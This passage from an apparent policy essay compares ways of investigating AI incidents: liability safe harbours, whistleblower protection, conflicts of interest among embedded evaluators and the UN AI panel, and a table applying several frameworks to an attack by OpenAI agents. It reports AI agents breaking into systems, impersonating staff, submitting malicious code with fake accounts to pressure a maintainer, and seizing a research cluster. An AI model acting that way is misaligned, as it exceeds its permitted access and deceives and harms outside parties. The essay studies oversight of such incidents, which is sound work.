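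Mandatory reporting could add to the legal risk that already discourages companies from writing frank accounts. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, therefore recommends a safe harbour that protects companies from liability arising from their reports, and penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting.

A safe harbour could also leave victims without a remedy if it were too broad. It should cover the report but not the conduct it describes, so that victims could still sue over the harm and use evidence from other sources. A similar rule keeps the NTSB's conclusions, but not its factual reports, out of damages suits. Companies should also lose the protection if they report late or leave out important facts they knew.

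Employees can report what their employer leaves out, but they need protection. San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* found that lawmakers had weakened SB 53's whistleblower protections before Newsom signed the bill.

Neely (2026), a technology consultant, argues in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* that voluntary reports can do much of a regulator's job before there is any law. Neely describes an October 2026 test in which the evaluation company Trajectory Labs gave AI agents an impossible task. The agents looked for answers on the live website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, where they tried to break into the database and impersonated staff. Trajectory and Epoch published separate accounts on the same day, and Trajectory's detailed its own oversight failures. Neely thinks each organisation was candid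 because it knew the other would publish.

This is a good explanation, but it applies only when the victim notices. The victims that Anthropic contacted after its own break-ins had not noticed them, so if the company had kept quiet, there would have been no second account to contradict the company's.

### Investigators' own ties

Few people understand frontier models well enough to investigate them, and the best way to understand one is to work closely with its developer. Abdullahi's *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (2026) reports that in October Anthropic gave METR researchers the same access to its internal systems as employees. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that evaluators need this access because incidents like the Hugging Face attack arise long before a model is finished, when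 outsiders usually haven't seen it.

Apollo has a stake in the argument because it sells software for monitoring AI agents and was taking steps to become an embedded evaluator. Its point about timing is still correct, because OpenAI's main model was a prototype that would never have reached a pre-release test.

Someone who works beside a developer's staff for months may come to share their outlook, so an embedded evaluator is better placed to spot an incident than to judge it. The evaluator could report the incident and show other investigators where to look, like a party to an NTSB investigation. A separate team, whose members owned no shares in the developer and did no other work for it, could then write the conclusions.

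Moving incident investigations to a public body doesn't remove conflicts of interest. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members and assesses the science of AI, not individual incidents. Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had helped to finance OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies it had assessed. The UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest, but disclosing a conflict doesn't remove it. Ties to a company's funders are a weaker conflict than payment by the company, and they don't show that anyone changed a finding.

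Tech Policy Press' *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* makes the same criticism of the panel's first report, which named the panel's funders (the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not how much each had given. The problem goes back to the panel's creation. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, governments could not agree on detailed principles and set the panel up without saying how it would make its rules. At the UN's climate panel, by contrast, a body of member states decides the rules on conflicts of interest. This solves one problem of independence, but the same governments also approve the panel's summary for policymakers line by line, which creates another.

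National loyalties can count as a stake too. When the UN General Assembly appointed the AI panel, Ukraine's representative objected to Russia's nominee. UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* reports the claim that this person managed a leading state-owned bank. Ukraine, at war with Russia, was hardly neutral, but others could check whether the nominee had held that job.

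Government testers can also cause incidents themselves. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had to investigate its own July 2026 test, in which Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI had an interest in blaming the model, since it had run the test and supplied the internet access. AISI (2026) published an incident report first and a study of the model's behaviour in October, and said it had also improved its own security and monitoring. Anthropic, which had more reason to blame the test, analysed the model separately, so readers can put more trust in whatever the two accounts agree on.

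### Making sure that something changes

The NTSB can recommend changes but not require them, and Tesla did not reply to some of the NTSB's recommendations. US law gives the transportation secretary 90 days to reply to the NTSB but sets no deadline for manufacturers. To avoid the same problem with AI, GovAI proposes requiring developers to plan fixes and having someone check that they made them.

An investigator with the power to order changes might get less cooperation, because staff would treat every interview as the start of a prosecution. The usual solution is to give that power to a separate regulator. The investigator publishes recommendations, the developer must answer each one publicly by a fixed date, and the regulator decides whether to order changes. This takes longer than a direct order, so an emergency power like the one in the FRONTIER Act would still be useful when a dangerous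 model is running.

Other developers also need to learn from incidents. Several leading companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, have agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) notes that it is unclear how they use the agreement in practice. In any case, Anthropic began checking its own tests only after OpenAI's public announcement in July.

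### The Hugging Face inquiry on different terms

The terms that OpenAI gave METR and Redwood show how much these proposals differ in practice. The table applies three of the proposals to the same attack, assuming that OpenAI complied.

| Term | OpenAI's inquiry | METR's framework | GovAI's recommendations | LawAI's federal investigator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts it | OpenAI | Still OpenAI | The law, if the incident is serious enough | The agency, if a legal trigger applies |
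| Questions | Seven, all about the agents and the test | Adds training, wider patterns and planned fixes | Adds a plan to fix failures, with follow-up | Adds OpenAI's own conduct |
| Records | About 1,300 transcripts that OpenAI supplied | Complete transcripts and searches of training data | Whatever the law had told OpenAI to preserve | Whatever the agency demands |
| Main model | No access | Investigators run it themselves | Available if the law required OpenAI to preserve it | The agency can examine it |
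| Publication | OpenAI can remove non-public information | The company may still withhold non-public evidence | Lessons must reach other developers | The law decides what stays confidential |

METR's framework would have changed the scientific analysis most. Investigators could have checked OpenAI's claim that the attack was an unusual "outlier" by looking for similar behaviour in training and rerunning the agents in other settings. But the framework would have left OpenAI in charge of inviting the investigators, and because it concentrates on the models, they might not have learned why on-call staff let the June run continue.

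A federal investigator could have questioned those staff under oath, and would have had good reason to examine the events of 19 July, when agents took control of an OpenAI research cluster. But LawAI's safeguard against fishing expeditions, which confines an investigation to one incident, might have let OpenAI argue that this was a separate event. The safeguard could therefore recreate the problem of a narrow scope. Letting the agency decide which events belong together, subject to appeal, would reduce that risk.

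CSET's system would have given Hugging Face an official place to report the attack on 16 July, before anyone knew whose agents were responsible. The FRONTIER Act would have changed the inquiry least. Its auditors might have noticed beforehand that OpenAI's monitoring was weak, but the attack was probably too small to count as a catastrophic risk.

Speed is the main argument for keeping something like the original inquiry. METR and Redwood published six weeks after the attack, whereas the NTSB took 23 months to investigate the Mountain View crash. In that time, an AI developer might replace its model several times. The two approaches can be combined, with a short inquiry to establish the basic facts and a compulsory one to examine root causes and the company's conduct. For the compulsory inquiry, the developer would need to start preserving evidence on the first day, including the model itself.
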